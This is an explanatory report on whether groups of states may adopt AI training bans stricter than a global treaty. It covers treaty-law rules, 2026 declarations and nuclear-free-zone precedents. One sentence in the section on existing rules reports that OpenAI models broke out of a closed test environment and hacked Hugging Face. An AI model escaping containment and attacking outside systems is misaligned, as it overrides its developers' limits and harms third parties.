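# Regional AI bans stricter than a global treaty, and the risk that developers move

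## What a regional AI ban would be, and which international rules exist

A regional AI ban is an agreement among a group of states, usually neighbours, to prohibit certain AI systems or activities, and it is stricter than the global treaty they belong to. Groups of states have made such bans for nuclear weapons and hazardous waste. For AI the idea is still mostly hypothetical, since no global treaty banning AI systems was in force in December 2026. Governments and AI companies issued several declarations on advanced AI between September and November of that year, and the leaders of some twenty countries asked UN members to explore a new international institution for it. If such efforts produce a treaty, its rules will have to suit many states with very different interests, and some of those states will probably want to forbid more than it does.

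### An invented example: five states and a lower limit

Training is the stage at which a developer builds an AI model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers using very large amounts of data. Lawmakers often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations this takes, as a rough stand-in for how capable the model will be. A hypothetical treaty with 150 member states bans any training run above 10²⁷ operations (a 1 followed by 27 zeros). Five neighbouring members consider this limit too high and want one of 10²⁶, ten times lower. If they adopted it, a company planning a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations could go ahead in 145 of the member states but would break the law in the other five.

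All 150 states are parties to the treaty. A party is a state or organisation that has accepted a treaty's obligations and for which the treaty is in force. A state that has signed but still has to ratify is not yet a party. The regional ban is the 10²⁶ limit. Whether the five may adopt it depends first on what kind of limit the treaty sets.

If the treaty said only that "no party shall allow a training run above 10²⁷ operations", it would set a floor, a minimum level of strictness that parties may exceed. If it also required every party to allow runs below the limit, the rule would be a ceiling as well, and parties could not be stricter. Floor and ceiling refer here to strictness, not to the number of operations, so the five states' lower limit is a stricter rule than the treaty's. States with large AI industries would have a reason to ask for the added requirement, since it would assure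 their companies that a run lawful under the treaty is lawful in every party. Negotiators might also leave the point open, in which case lawyers would have to settle it from the general law of treaties.

A carve-out is a treaty provision that lets some parties follow different rules. For the five states, it might be a clause that lets any group of parties agree on a lower limit for their own territories. The five need such a clause if the treaty forbids stricter rules, but if the treaty only sets minimum rules, the clause removes doubt and changes little.

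Below, "carve-out" means room for stricter rules unless the text says otherwise. People also use the term for an exemption that allows looser rules, which has very different effects. Suppose a sixth state gets permission for its national laboratory to train models with up to 10²⁸ operations. If the parties fear what a model of that size could do, this one laboratory may be enough to cause the harm that everyone else gave up their own large models to avoid. The five states' lower limit cannot create that risk, because it doesn't allow larger models than the treaty does. It will probably shift training runs between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations to other parties, where the treaty permits them anyway. The outcome is worse if the developer moves to a country outside the treaty, where no limit applies.

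### Building, selling, using, exporting

The ban in the example is on building a model, so it applies where the computers are. A company can comply by training its model in a data centre across the border. Unless the five states add other rules, the company can then offer the finished model to their citizens over the internet, so the region loses the industry even though its citizens can still use the model.

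A ban on selling applies to every company that wants customers in the region, wherever it trained the model. A company can't avoid the ban by moving its data centre; it has to change the model or give up the market. The pressure on the company depends on the size of that market, so five small countries have far less leverage than a bloc of several hundred million people.

A ban on use applies to the hospitals, police forces, employers and private individuals inside the region, most of whom will not move away. It can also cover models that nobody sells, such as those whose developers put the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) online for anyone to download. Enforcement is harder, though, because a government can monitor a handful of large developers much more easily than millions of users.

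An export ban stops people in the region from sending models, or the chips and services needed to make them, outside it. The ban has little effect unless the region has something that outsiders cannot easily get elsewhere. If it does, the ban can slow development in countries that never agreed to any limit, which a rule about the five states' own data centres cannot do.

Some campaigners already treat these targets separately. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. In *Statement*, a reaction to the UN debates of September 2026, Aguirre (2026) urged every country to halt the development of the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He separately demanded that countries bar from their markets any company that cannot meet basic safety requirements.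 If the five states adopted both measures, the halt would stop such development within their borders, but only the market ban would affect a company that has never had an office or a server there.

### The rules that exist

As of December 2026, no global treaty bans any AI system, whatever its size or purpose. Europe has gone furthest regionally. The EU's AI Act prohibits certain practices, and the Council of Europe has a convention on AI. Governments have failed to agree even on a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons.

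In 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel to assess AI's risks and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in which states discuss rules. Neither body can forbid anything. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, according to *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* (정, 2026), a Korean report from the Assembly.

Pressure for something stronger rose that summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia called the fears overblown (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

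#### The Call for Control, 21 September

Shortly before the General Assembly's annual debate, a group of leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Frontier models are among the most capable of their time. The office of Finland's president published the call with 22 signatures, from 20 countries and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). Eight of the countries are in the EU: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The call remained open for other leaders to endorse.

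The signatories asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments and regional organisations to develop and coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They asked UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

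That last idea is the closest to the invented treaty because it also involves a threshold. But the invented treaty makes a run above the limit illegal, while under the Call a model above the threshold leads to a meeting. Regional organisations would also have a modest role, helping to align standards rather than setting tougher ones for their own region. The text doesn't rule out a stricter regional ban or provide for one.

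Most of the countries that matter most to AI development had not signed by the next day, including the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Although Britain had not signed, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency.

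#### The American refusal and the White House accord

On 22 September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. Later that day, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). Trump said he would not stifle the growth of something "bigger than the industrial revolution", and that the Department of Justice would keep a close watch on the technology, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

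The French president, Emmanuel Macron, offered the Assembly another plan, in which countries would pool money and computing power to develop an advanced open-source model and avoid depending on the great powers. Countries can evidently work together to build AI as well as to restrict it, and a country might want to do both. If one of the invented five joined such a project, its own 10²⁶ limit could conflict with the project's plans.

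On 23 September Altman, Amodei and Hugging Face's Clément Delangue briefed the UN Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Six days later the American companies made their commitments to the White House instead, when Amodei, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI joined Trump in signing a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, pointed out that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Later sections use the term in its usual sense, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

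Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out the terms. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
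- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly on standards. They accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but for now the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The accord is not a treaty, since the US government is the only government involved. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, a column in Pakistan's *Express Tribune*, objected that the accord does not legally compel the signatories to act and does not deal with autonomous weapons.

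Mahmood also gave a reason to doubt that a global treaty is close. By some estimates, American laboratories are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and according to Mahmood, policymakers in Washington want to extend that lead to as much as two years before they negotiate with Beijing. If that is right, states that want binding limits soon may have to agree on them among themselves first.

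#### The Paris declaration, 9 November

France returned to the subject in November with a text signed by both governments and companies. The Élysée published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Dutch government calls it the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government lists nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. France, Japan and the United Kingdom had not joined the September Call. The United States and China are again absent, and only two of the six companies in the White House accord, Anthropic and OpenAI, are on the list.

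The signatories promised to set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also promised channels for sharing information on serious incidents, with protection for whistleblowers. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build in ways to shut down models they control, even during training and internal use.

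The declaration's signatories committed themselves to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", which lets each country decide how strict its standards are. In the five-state example, a state could set a demanding standard, and a company that signed would have promised, at least politically, to meet it. But promising to meet safety standards falls short of promising to accept a ban on certain models, and the declaration does not prohibit any system or limit training.

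The text also has no provisions on ratification, entry into force or penalties, and the Dutch government lists it under diplomatic statements. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power. The French and Dutch versions include verification among the areas where results are urgent, but the same sentence in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits it. Leaving verification out of a ban would be a serious omission, because a limit on training does little if nobody can check how large a training run was.

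### Three questions for the five states

No global AI treaty currently sets a minimum level of restriction for the five states to exceed, or a maximum that would stop them. They could adopt their 10²⁶ limit tomorrow, although their trade agreements and other commitments might get in the way. A global treaty would raise three questions. The first is whether some parties may set stricter limits than the rest. The second is how the two sets of rules would fit together if they may, for instance when a company works both in one of the five states and in a country that applies only the global limit. The third is whether developers would leave, since the company planning a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations could choose from 145 other parties and every country that never joined.

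## When treaty law lets some states go further than the rest

A government may promise more than its neighbours unless it has already promised not to, or the new promise would break one of the few rules that no agreement can override, such as the prohibitions of genocide and slavery. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, refused to presume restrictions on the independence of states. So the five neighbours don't need a rule authorising their limit of 10²⁶ operations, and anyone who objects to the limit must identify an obligation that it breaks.

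Most of the rules for finding such an obligation are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty about how states make, interpret, change and end treaties. The International Law Commission drafted the convention, which entered into force on 27 January 1980. The Commission is a body of lawyers elected by the UN General Assembly to codify and develop international law. Its later study of what happens when specialised treaties multiply, *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006), contains 42 conclusions. Fragmentation here means the splitting of international law into separate bodies of rules, such as trade law and environmental law, which may conflict.

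The conclusions do not bind states. The Commission "took note" of them, according to a United Nations summary. They are based on a longer analysis by the study group's chairman, Martti Koskenniemi. Several governments praised the work when the General Assembly's legal committee discussed it. According to a United Nations press report, Germany's delegate said that everyone felt some uneasiness about fragmentation but that the exact worry was hard to pin down.

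### What the treaty itself provides

A treaty can include a savings clause that preserves its parties' right to go further than it requires. Article VII of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty preserves the right of groups of states to keep nuclear weapons out of their territories, and the Council of Europe's AI convention leaves its parties free to give wider protection. The five could rely on such a clause in the AI treaty, but only for measures its wording covers. If it allowed groups of parties to set "lower limits on training within their own territories", it would cover the 10²⁶ limit but not a joint ban on exporting chips. The five would also have to notify the other parties of their plan unless the treaty waived this requirement, because the Vienna Convention requires notice even of agreements that a treaty permits.

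The opposite clause might read, "Each party shall allow training runs of up to 10²⁷ operations." Each of the five would then owe the other 145 parties a duty to allow those runs, and the five couldn't end that duty by agreeing among themselves.

States that want a stricter ban could propose an amendment to the treaty. The International Law Commission's 1966 draft of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gave every party the right to be notified of a proposed amendment and to take part in deciding on it and negotiating it. But an amendment does not bind a party that declines it. By the 1960s, treaties had so many members that getting all of them to agree had become virtually impossible, so states increasingly let amendments take effect among those willing to accept them.

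That practice doesn't help much with a ceiling. If 100 of the other parties accepted a new clause allowing lower limits and 45 refused, the five would still owe the 45 the permission in the original text. They would need every party to accept the clause, unless the treaty lets a majority amend it for all. They could also withdraw, if the treaty allows it, which would free them from the ceiling but also end the other parties' promises to them.

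### Article 41, test by test

If a treaty has no clause on the subject, Article 41 of the Vienna Convention allows two or more parties to modify the treaty among themselves, on certain conditions. This is called an inter se agreement, from the Latin for "among themselves".

First, the treaty must not prohibit the modification. The International Law Commission wrote in 2006 of agreements that a treaty has not "specifically prohibited", but the Convention does not use the word "specifically", and a prohibition can follow from the treaty's other requirements. If the parties had promised to apply identical limits everywhere, a separate limit for five of them would break that promise even if no article mentioned regional agreements.

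The agreement also may not affect how the other parties enjoy their rights or perform their obligations under the treaty. If the five build fewer large data centres, a chipmaker in another country will sell fewer chips, but its government has no claim unless the treaty gave it a right to those sales. Effects on obligations can be less obvious. Suppose every party must report its companies' large training runs to a joint inspectorate, wherever the computers are. If the five agreed to keep the records of their data centres secret, other governments could no longer complete their reports, and the agreement would fail this test even if it did not change the limit on training.

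The agreement must also respect the treaty's object and purpose, meaning what the parties made it for. It may not concern a provision if any departure from it (a "derogation") would be incompatible with carrying out that purpose effectively. If the AI treaty exists only to prevent dangerous training runs, a lower limit serves its purpose. But if the parties also made it to spread the benefits of AI, a poor country could argue that five rich neighbours had upset the balance the parties agreed to. The Commission's conclusions give this argument some support, because they list harm to the balance of rights and obligations established by a general rule as one reason for that rule to prevail over a special one.

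Finally, the five must notify the other parties that they intend to conclude the agreement and how it would modify the treaty. The others can protest, but Article 41 gives them no veto, and it sets no deadline for the notice or penalty for omitting it. Specialists disagree about whether one notice is enough. *Article 41. Agreements to modify multilateral treaties between certain of the parties* (Dörr and Schmalenbach, 2012) cites Paul Reuter for the view that the group must also give notice of the finished agreement, and Mark Villiger for a different view. The five can easily avoid the problem by sending both notices.

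### Does a stricter agreement modify the treaty?

Article 41 covers agreements that modify a treaty, and it is debatable whether a stricter agreement does so. On a narrow reading, an agreement modifies a treaty only if it changes what the parties owe one another under it. Each of the five states would still owe the other 149 parties a ban on runs above 10²⁷, and would also owe its four neighbours a new duty. On this reading, the five would not need Article 41's permission or have to give notice.

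The International Law Commission read Article 41 more broadly. It described inter se agreements as an "often used technique" for parties willing to take "more effective or more far-reaching measures" towards the original treaty's purpose. On this reading, a stricter regional limit is an ordinary use of the article.

In 1966 the drafters gave disarmament treaties as an example of treaties whose substantive provisions some parties may not modify among themselves, because this would be incompatible with the treaty's purpose. They presumably meant agreements that loosen the rules. But on the broad reading, stricter agreements are modifications too, so a lawyer could use the same example against states that want to disarm further than the rest, which would be absurd. The sensible view is that a state that does more than the minimum still meets it, whether or not its agreement is called a modification.

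The choice of label rarely changes the outcome. An agreement that only adds to the treaty still can't release the five from what they owe the other parties, so those parties' rights are protected either way. The practical difference is mostly the duty to give notice, and the five could give it while stating that they don't consider themselves obliged to.

Some agreements both add to a treaty and modify it. Suppose the treaty gives every party a right to buy chips from every other party. If the five agreed to a lower limit and also agreed to stop selling chips to one another, the limit would add to the treaty, but the end of sales would modify it, because each of the five would give up its right to buy from the other four. They may do that because nobody outside the group loses anything the treaty guaranteed.

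### When two treaties cover the same training run

The International Law Commission considers two rules to be in conflict only if they point to incompatible decisions and someone must choose between them. A treaty floor of 10²⁷ and a regional limit of 10²⁶ don't conflict in this sense, because a state that stops every run above the lower figure also stops every run above the higher one.

If the global treaty required its parties to allow the runs in between, the regional agreement would conflict with it, and Article 30 of the Vienna Convention, which covers successive treaties on the same subject, would apply. When all the parties to an earlier treaty have joined a later one, the earlier treaty applies only where it is compatible with the later one. When only some of them have joined, the later treaty prevails only among the states that belong to both. A state that belongs to both and a state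 that belongs to only one are bound by the treaty they share. So even if the five made their regional agreement after the global treaty, they could not rely on it against the other 145.

The stricter states may well act first, and a later global treaty could then override their limit. Suppose they adopt the 10²⁶ limit in 2027 and three years later join a global treaty that obliges its parties to allow runs of up to 10²⁷. The later treaty would displace their limit even among themselves. If it set only a minimum level of restriction, their stricter limit would stay in force alongside it.

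The five could guard against this by insisting that the global treaty include a clause preserving existing regional agreements, because Article 30 gives effect to clauses that make one treaty subject to another. The Commission advised states to write such clauses clearly, aim them at particular provisions and, where appropriate, link them to a way of settling disputes. A clause stating that groups of parties may keep or adopt lower limits on training compute would leave much less room for argument than one stating that the treaty "shall not prejudice regional cooperation on AI".

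The Commission found no general rule on which treaty a state should honour when it cannot keep both, and the state may be held responsible for breaking the other. Which treaty came later matters most when the two belong to the same system or pursue similar aims. If the five's limit conflicted with an agreement on another subject, such as trade, the later one would not automatically prevail, and governments should try to accommodate both. Courts have decided few such cases. In *Slivenko v. Latvia* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights refused to let an earlier treaty between Latvia and Russia limit Latvia's duties under the European Convention on Human Rights.

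### Countries that stay outside

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state outside it unless that state consents. The states outside the five's regional agreement include the other 145 parties to the global treaty and every country that joined neither. The five therefore can't oblige a neighbouring government to stop a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations in its own data centres, and can only decide what they themselves allow, buy and sell.

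A treaty can give rights to a state outside it more easily than it can impose duties. The state must accept a duty in writing, but the law presumes that it assents to a right until it indicates otherwise. This could matter if the global treaty promised countries outside it, for example, access to tools for testing whether a model is dangerous. According to the commentary published by the United Nations, members of the International Law Commission disagreed in 1964 about when such a right exists. Some thought it exists only once the outside state accepts it, and others thought it exists until that state refuses it. They concluded that the two views would give much the same results in almost every case, and wrote a rule compatible with both.

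A treaty gives an outside country a right only if the parties intended to create a right and not just a benefit. In 1932, in a dispute between France and Switzerland over customs-free zones, the Permanent Court of International Justice warned against presuming that intention lightly. If the parties also meant the right to be irrevocable, they can't withdraw it without the outside country's consent. A regional ban on exporting AI tools could therefore violate the rights of a country that belongs to neither treaty.

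A treaty rule can also bind states outside the treaty if it becomes custom, which is general practice that states accept as law. The commentary mentions the Hague Conventions on land warfare, whose rules came to bind states that had never joined them. Those states are bound by the custom, which the treaty merely records. A ban on a particular use of AI might one day spread this way. A figure such as 10²⁷ seems unlikely to become custom, because governments would probably have to revise it as training methods improve.

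### Reading one treaty in the light of others

Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take into account relevant rules of international law that apply "in the relations between the parties". The International Law Commission combined this with a general principle of harmonisation, under which lawyers should as far as possible read several rules on one issue as a single set of compatible obligations.

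The principle could help the five if the global treaty were ambiguous. Suppose it provides that "training runs of up to 10²⁷ operations remain lawful". This could mean that the treaty itself doesn't prohibit such runs, or that no party may prohibit them. The first reading has the advantage of avoiding a conflict with the regional limit, but clear evidence that the negotiators meant to rule out stricter limits would outweigh that advantage.

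The five can't use their own agreement to change what the global treaty means for everyone, because the agreement applies among five parties, not 150. Other treaties carry the most weight in interpreting a treaty when the same states belong to them, when they express customary international law, or when they are evidence of how the parties commonly understand a term. If the regional agreement contained a method of counting training compute that most countries had come to use, a court might consult it to interpret "training compute", but would have no reason to adopt the 10²⁶ limit too.

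Technical change can also alter what a treaty covers. An 1839 treaty between Belgium and the Netherlands gave Belgium a transit route to Germany. In 2005 arbitrators applied it to the modernisation of the railway on that route, because the parties had made the treaty for lasting commercial traffic and modern traffic needed the works. A rule about "the most capable models" would probably shift in a similar way as AI improves, but a limit of 10²⁷ operations would stay the same until the parties changed it, and the five might want a lower one before the others did.

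### Regional agreements and the UN Charter

The International Law Commission gave regional rules no special rank. In its conclusions, it treated rules for a geographical area, such as a treaty protecting a particular river, the same way as rules for a particular weapon. Both are special law, which usually takes priority over general law because it fits the circumstances better. Special rules may lose that priority if they would frustrate the purpose of the general rules or harm states that the general rules benefit. The general law still fills any gaps, and it applies again if the special arrangement fails. If the five set up a regional AI agency and it collapsed, the global limit would still bind them.

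Article 52 of the United Nations Charter, in Chapter VIII, allows regional arrangements on matters of international peace and security that are suitable for regional action, provided the arrangements are consistent with the UN's purposes and principles. The five could invoke it if they considered advanced AI a threat to peace, but they don't have to, since states conclude regional agreements on fisheries and data protection without it. Article 53 bars regional bodies from taking enforcement action without the Security Council's authorisation, so although the five may inspect their own data centres, Article 52 would not entitle them to attack one across the border.

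Article 103 of the UN Charter ranks members' obligations under the Charter, including binding decisions of the Security Council, above their obligations under any other agreement. If the Council ordered all states to stop training runs above 10²⁵ operations, that order would override any permission in the regional or global treaty to train larger models. The treaty rule would remain valid but would not apply where it conflicted with the order. Such an order is very unlikely while the United States, which has a veto in the Council, rejects global control of AI. Negotiating a global AI treaty at the UN would not by itself give the treaty the Charter's rank, so its defenders could not use Article 103 to override a stricter regional ban.

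### States that never joined the Vienna Convention

The Charter binds every UN member, but the Vienna Convention binds only the states that have joined it. The United States, France and India have not joined, so its rules bind them only where those rules are also customary international law.

Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties almost certainly applies as customary law even to states outside the Convention, because it follows from the principle that states must consent to their treaty obligations. The interpretation rules in Article 31 almost certainly do too. In the 2003 *Oil Platforms* case, the International Court of Justice relied on Article 31(3)(c) in a dispute between Iran and the United States, neither of which is a party to the Convention. The details of Article 30 are less certain, but its rule for treaties with different members is hard to reject, because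 without it a state could escape a promise to one state by making a conflicting promise to another.

For the same reason, the part of Article 41 that protects the other parties' rights very probably binds all states. The duty to notify is the part least likely to be customary law. India's delegate called it an unnecessary burden on the states making the agreement at a meeting of Asian and African legal experts in December 1967, according to records published by the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization (AALCO). One delegate's remark about a draft is weak evidence of what states accept as law, but India has never joined the Convention. If one of the five were a country outside the Convention, like India, the other parties would do better to write a notice requirement into the AI treaty than to rely on custom.

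### The five-state example in three versions

Suppose now that the global treaty prohibits training runs above 10²⁷ operations and has no clause on regional agreements. Its only article on chip trade entitles every party to obtain AI chips for lawful civilian use and forbids the other parties to obstruct delivery.

#### A lower limit at home

The five prohibit runs above 10²⁶ operations in their own territories and do nothing else. This is lawful because the treaty doesn't forbid it, no other party has a right to have models trained in the five, and a lower limit helps prevent the runs that the treaty exists to prevent. The company planning a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations would have no basis for a complaint under the AI treaty, though it might seek compensation under an investment agreement if it had already built a data centre. The five should notify the other parties, for the reasons already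 given.

#### A lower limit and a block on chips

The five states fear that the run will take place in a neighbouring state instead. That neighbour is landlocked, belongs to the global treaty, and receives its chips through a port in one of the five. The five agree to stop all shipments of chips that could be used for runs above 10²⁶. The neighbour intends to stay below 10²⁷, so its use of the chips would be lawful under the treaty.

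On the text as given, the neighbour has the better case. The block appears to violate its right to obtain the chips, and under Article 34 it owes the five no duty to accept their lower limit. Different wording could change that. An exception for national security might cover the block. So might a clause that made deliveries "subject to the safety laws of the transit state", although the five would have to show that it allowed them to impose their own training limit on another country. If the treaty required parties only to "endeavour to facilitate" deliveries, the neighbour's claim would be much weaker.

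The five could ask the neighbour to agree to the block, perhaps in return for access to their data centres. Without that agreement, they could lose in court, and the neighbour might also try to suspend the training limit in its relations with them. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a party specially affected by a serious breach of an essential provision may suspend all or part of the treaty between itself and the state responsible. The neighbour would still owe the training limit to every other party. The five would be wise to put the lower limit and the block in separate agreements, so that a dispute over chips does not endanger the limit.

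#### A higher limit among the five

The five states agree to let one another train models with up to 10²⁸ operations. But each has promised all the other parties to prohibit runs above 10²⁷, and the five can't excuse one another from a promise also made to 145 other states, even if they notify those states of their agreement.

Some treaty obligations apply separately between each pair of states. Two states that have promised each other's diplomats certain tax exemptions can drop the exemptions between themselves without leaving any third country's diplomats worse off. A training limit can't be divided this way, because one oversized model, like the exempted national laboratory's, could harm every party. The agreement would fail the tests on other parties' rights and the treaty's purpose, and the first run above 10²⁷ would be a breach. The agreement would not automatically be void, but the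 five states could not rely on it against anyone else. The Vienna Convention reserves automatic invalidity mainly for treaties that conflict with peremptory norms, such as the prohibition of genocide.

### How a right to AI turns a floor into a partial ceiling

A right caused the trouble with the chip block, and negotiators will probably face demands for more such rights. The leaders who signed the Call for Control in September 2026 wanted countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise, and countries without large AI companies may refuse to accept limits unless they get something in return. A global treaty could then combine its minimum restrictions with a right to develop, use or obtain AI below the limit. How far that right restricts the five depends on who holds it and what it requires others to do.

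If the treaty recognises "the right of every party to develop AI for peaceful purposes", each state can decline to use that right. The five could ban runs above 10²⁶ at home and agree among themselves never to lift the ban. Measures aimed at other states, such as a campaign to cut off a neighbour's computing, might violate those states' right to develop AI, although the five could argue that the right does not oblige anyone to supply the computing.

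That argument fails if the treaty gives each party a right to obtain chips, models or computing services from the others. The five could still limit their own training more strictly than the treaty requires, but they could not lawfully block supplies to a party that respects the global limit.

The treaty would restrict the five most if it gave rights to developers, for example by saying "Companies of any party may train models of up to 10²⁷ operations in the territory of any other party." The five can waive this right for their own companies in one another's territories, but a company from one of the other 145 parties could insist on doing its run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations inside the region, and its government could complain if the five refused. The five could apply the lower limit only to their own companies, but this would put those companies at a disadvantage in their own countries. To keep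 a general ban, the five would have to get an exception added to that sentence before they ratified the treaty, such as "unless the law of that territory sets a lower limit".

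## Regional bans under global treaties on nuclear weapons and hazardous waste

More than a hundred states have banned nuclear weapons from their regions, although the global treaty on those weapons does not require them to. About thirty African states have banned imports of hazardous waste that a global treaty would let them accept. Both global treaties contain a savings clause that preserves the right to adopt stricter rules, so that right was never seriously in doubt. It was harder to get outsiders to respect the bans and to catch violators.

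### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves open

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, gives its parties unequal duties. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, may keep their weapons for now, but they must not pass them to others and must negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Every other party promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear material. Almost every country has joined. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

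NATO governments have for decades read the treaty as allowing a party to host another state's nuclear weapons as long as the owner keeps control of them. The United States has kept bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey on this basis, and Russia moved tactical nuclear weapons into Belarus in 2023. Many non-aligned governments say such arrangements break the treaty, but have not stopped them.

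Article VII of the NPT preserves the right of any group of states to conclude regional treaties that ensure "the total absence of nuclear weapons in their respective territories", as quoted in the United Nations' *Overview of Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zones*. Latin American governments had signed such a treaty in February 1967, more than a year before the NPT opened for signature, and Article VII made clear that the NPT would not displace it. Regional bans would probably have been lawful without this clause, because the NPT gives no state a right to station weapons abroad, so a ban does not take away any right of the other parties that Article 41 of the Vienna Convention would protect. Article VII mentions only the members' own territories, and the Southeast Asian states later extended their ban beyond those.

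The NPT also contains a right similar to the "right to AI" that could complicate a regional AI ban. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and commits them to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Austria has gone without nuclear power since a referendum in 1978 and has broken no commitment by doing so. Nuclear-weapon-free zones avoid conflict with this right by not restricting civilian reactors, and the UN Disarmament Commission recommended in its 1999 guidelines that new zones do the same.

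Limits on supply come closer to conflicting with the NPT. According to *20 years old* (Hall, 2026), an anniversary article for a physicians' anti-nuclear federation, the Central Asian zone treaty forbids its members to provide nuclear material to states unless they have both a comprehensive inspection agreement and the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access. The NPT requires inspections for such exports but not the Additional Protocol. Kazakhstan mines about two fifths of the world's uranium, so the stricter condition affects actual buyers. A country that Kazakhstan refused to supply could invoke Article IV of the NPT, but its case would be weak because the article only commits parties to facilitate exchange. The five states with the lower training limit could similarly make chip exports depend on inspections if the AI treaty's supply clause were as loosely worded.

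### The five zones

In 1975 the UN General Assembly defined a nuclear-weapon-free zone as an area where a group of states has freely agreed by treaty to ban all nuclear weapons, with an international system to verify the ban. Five zones in inhabited regions now meet this definition.

| Treaty | Region | Signed | In force | Parties | Nuclear powers' promise not to use nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
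| Tlatelolco | Latin America and the Caribbean | 1967 | 1969 | 33 | All five have ratified |
| Rarotonga | South Pacific | 1985 | 1986 | 13 | Four have ratified; the United States has only signed |
| Bangkok | Southeast Asia | 1995 | 1997 | 11 | None has signed |
| Pelindaba | Africa | 1996 | 2009 | More than 40 | Four have ratified; the United States has only signed |
| Semipalatinsk | Central Asia | 2006 | 2009 | 5 | Four have ratified; the United States has only signed |

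The last column is based on a UN list from December 2020 for Tlatelolco, Rarotonga and Pelindaba, and on sources from July and September 2026 for Bangkok and Semipalatinsk.

The disarmament group Article 36 (2014) counted 115 states in the zones, or 60% of the UN's members. That count includes African states that have yet to ratify and excludes Timor-Leste, which has since joined the Bangkok treaty. Together with Antarctica and Mongolia, which have separate nuclear-free arrangements, the zones cover more than half of the world's land but only about 39% of its people. Most other people live in nuclear-armed states.

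All five treaties forbid members to make, acquire or test nuclear weapons, or to host anyone else's. The hosting ban is their main addition to the NPT. Each treaty also has its own provisions. The Central Asian treaty bans even research on nuclear weapons. The Bangkok treaty forbids members to dump radioactive waste at sea within its zone. The African treaty requires members to dismantle any nuclear device they built before it came into force, and it prohibits armed attacks on nuclear installations.

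A ban on hosting nuclear weapons is harder to lift when it is in a treaty than when a country adopts it alone. Finland amended its law in June 2026 to allow nuclear weapons on its territory, and in October Lithuania's parliament took a first vote to remove a similar ban from the constitution. A Central Asian government that wanted to do the same would first have to leave the treaty. It would have to decide that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests and then give twelve months' notice, during which its neighbours could try to persuade it to stay.

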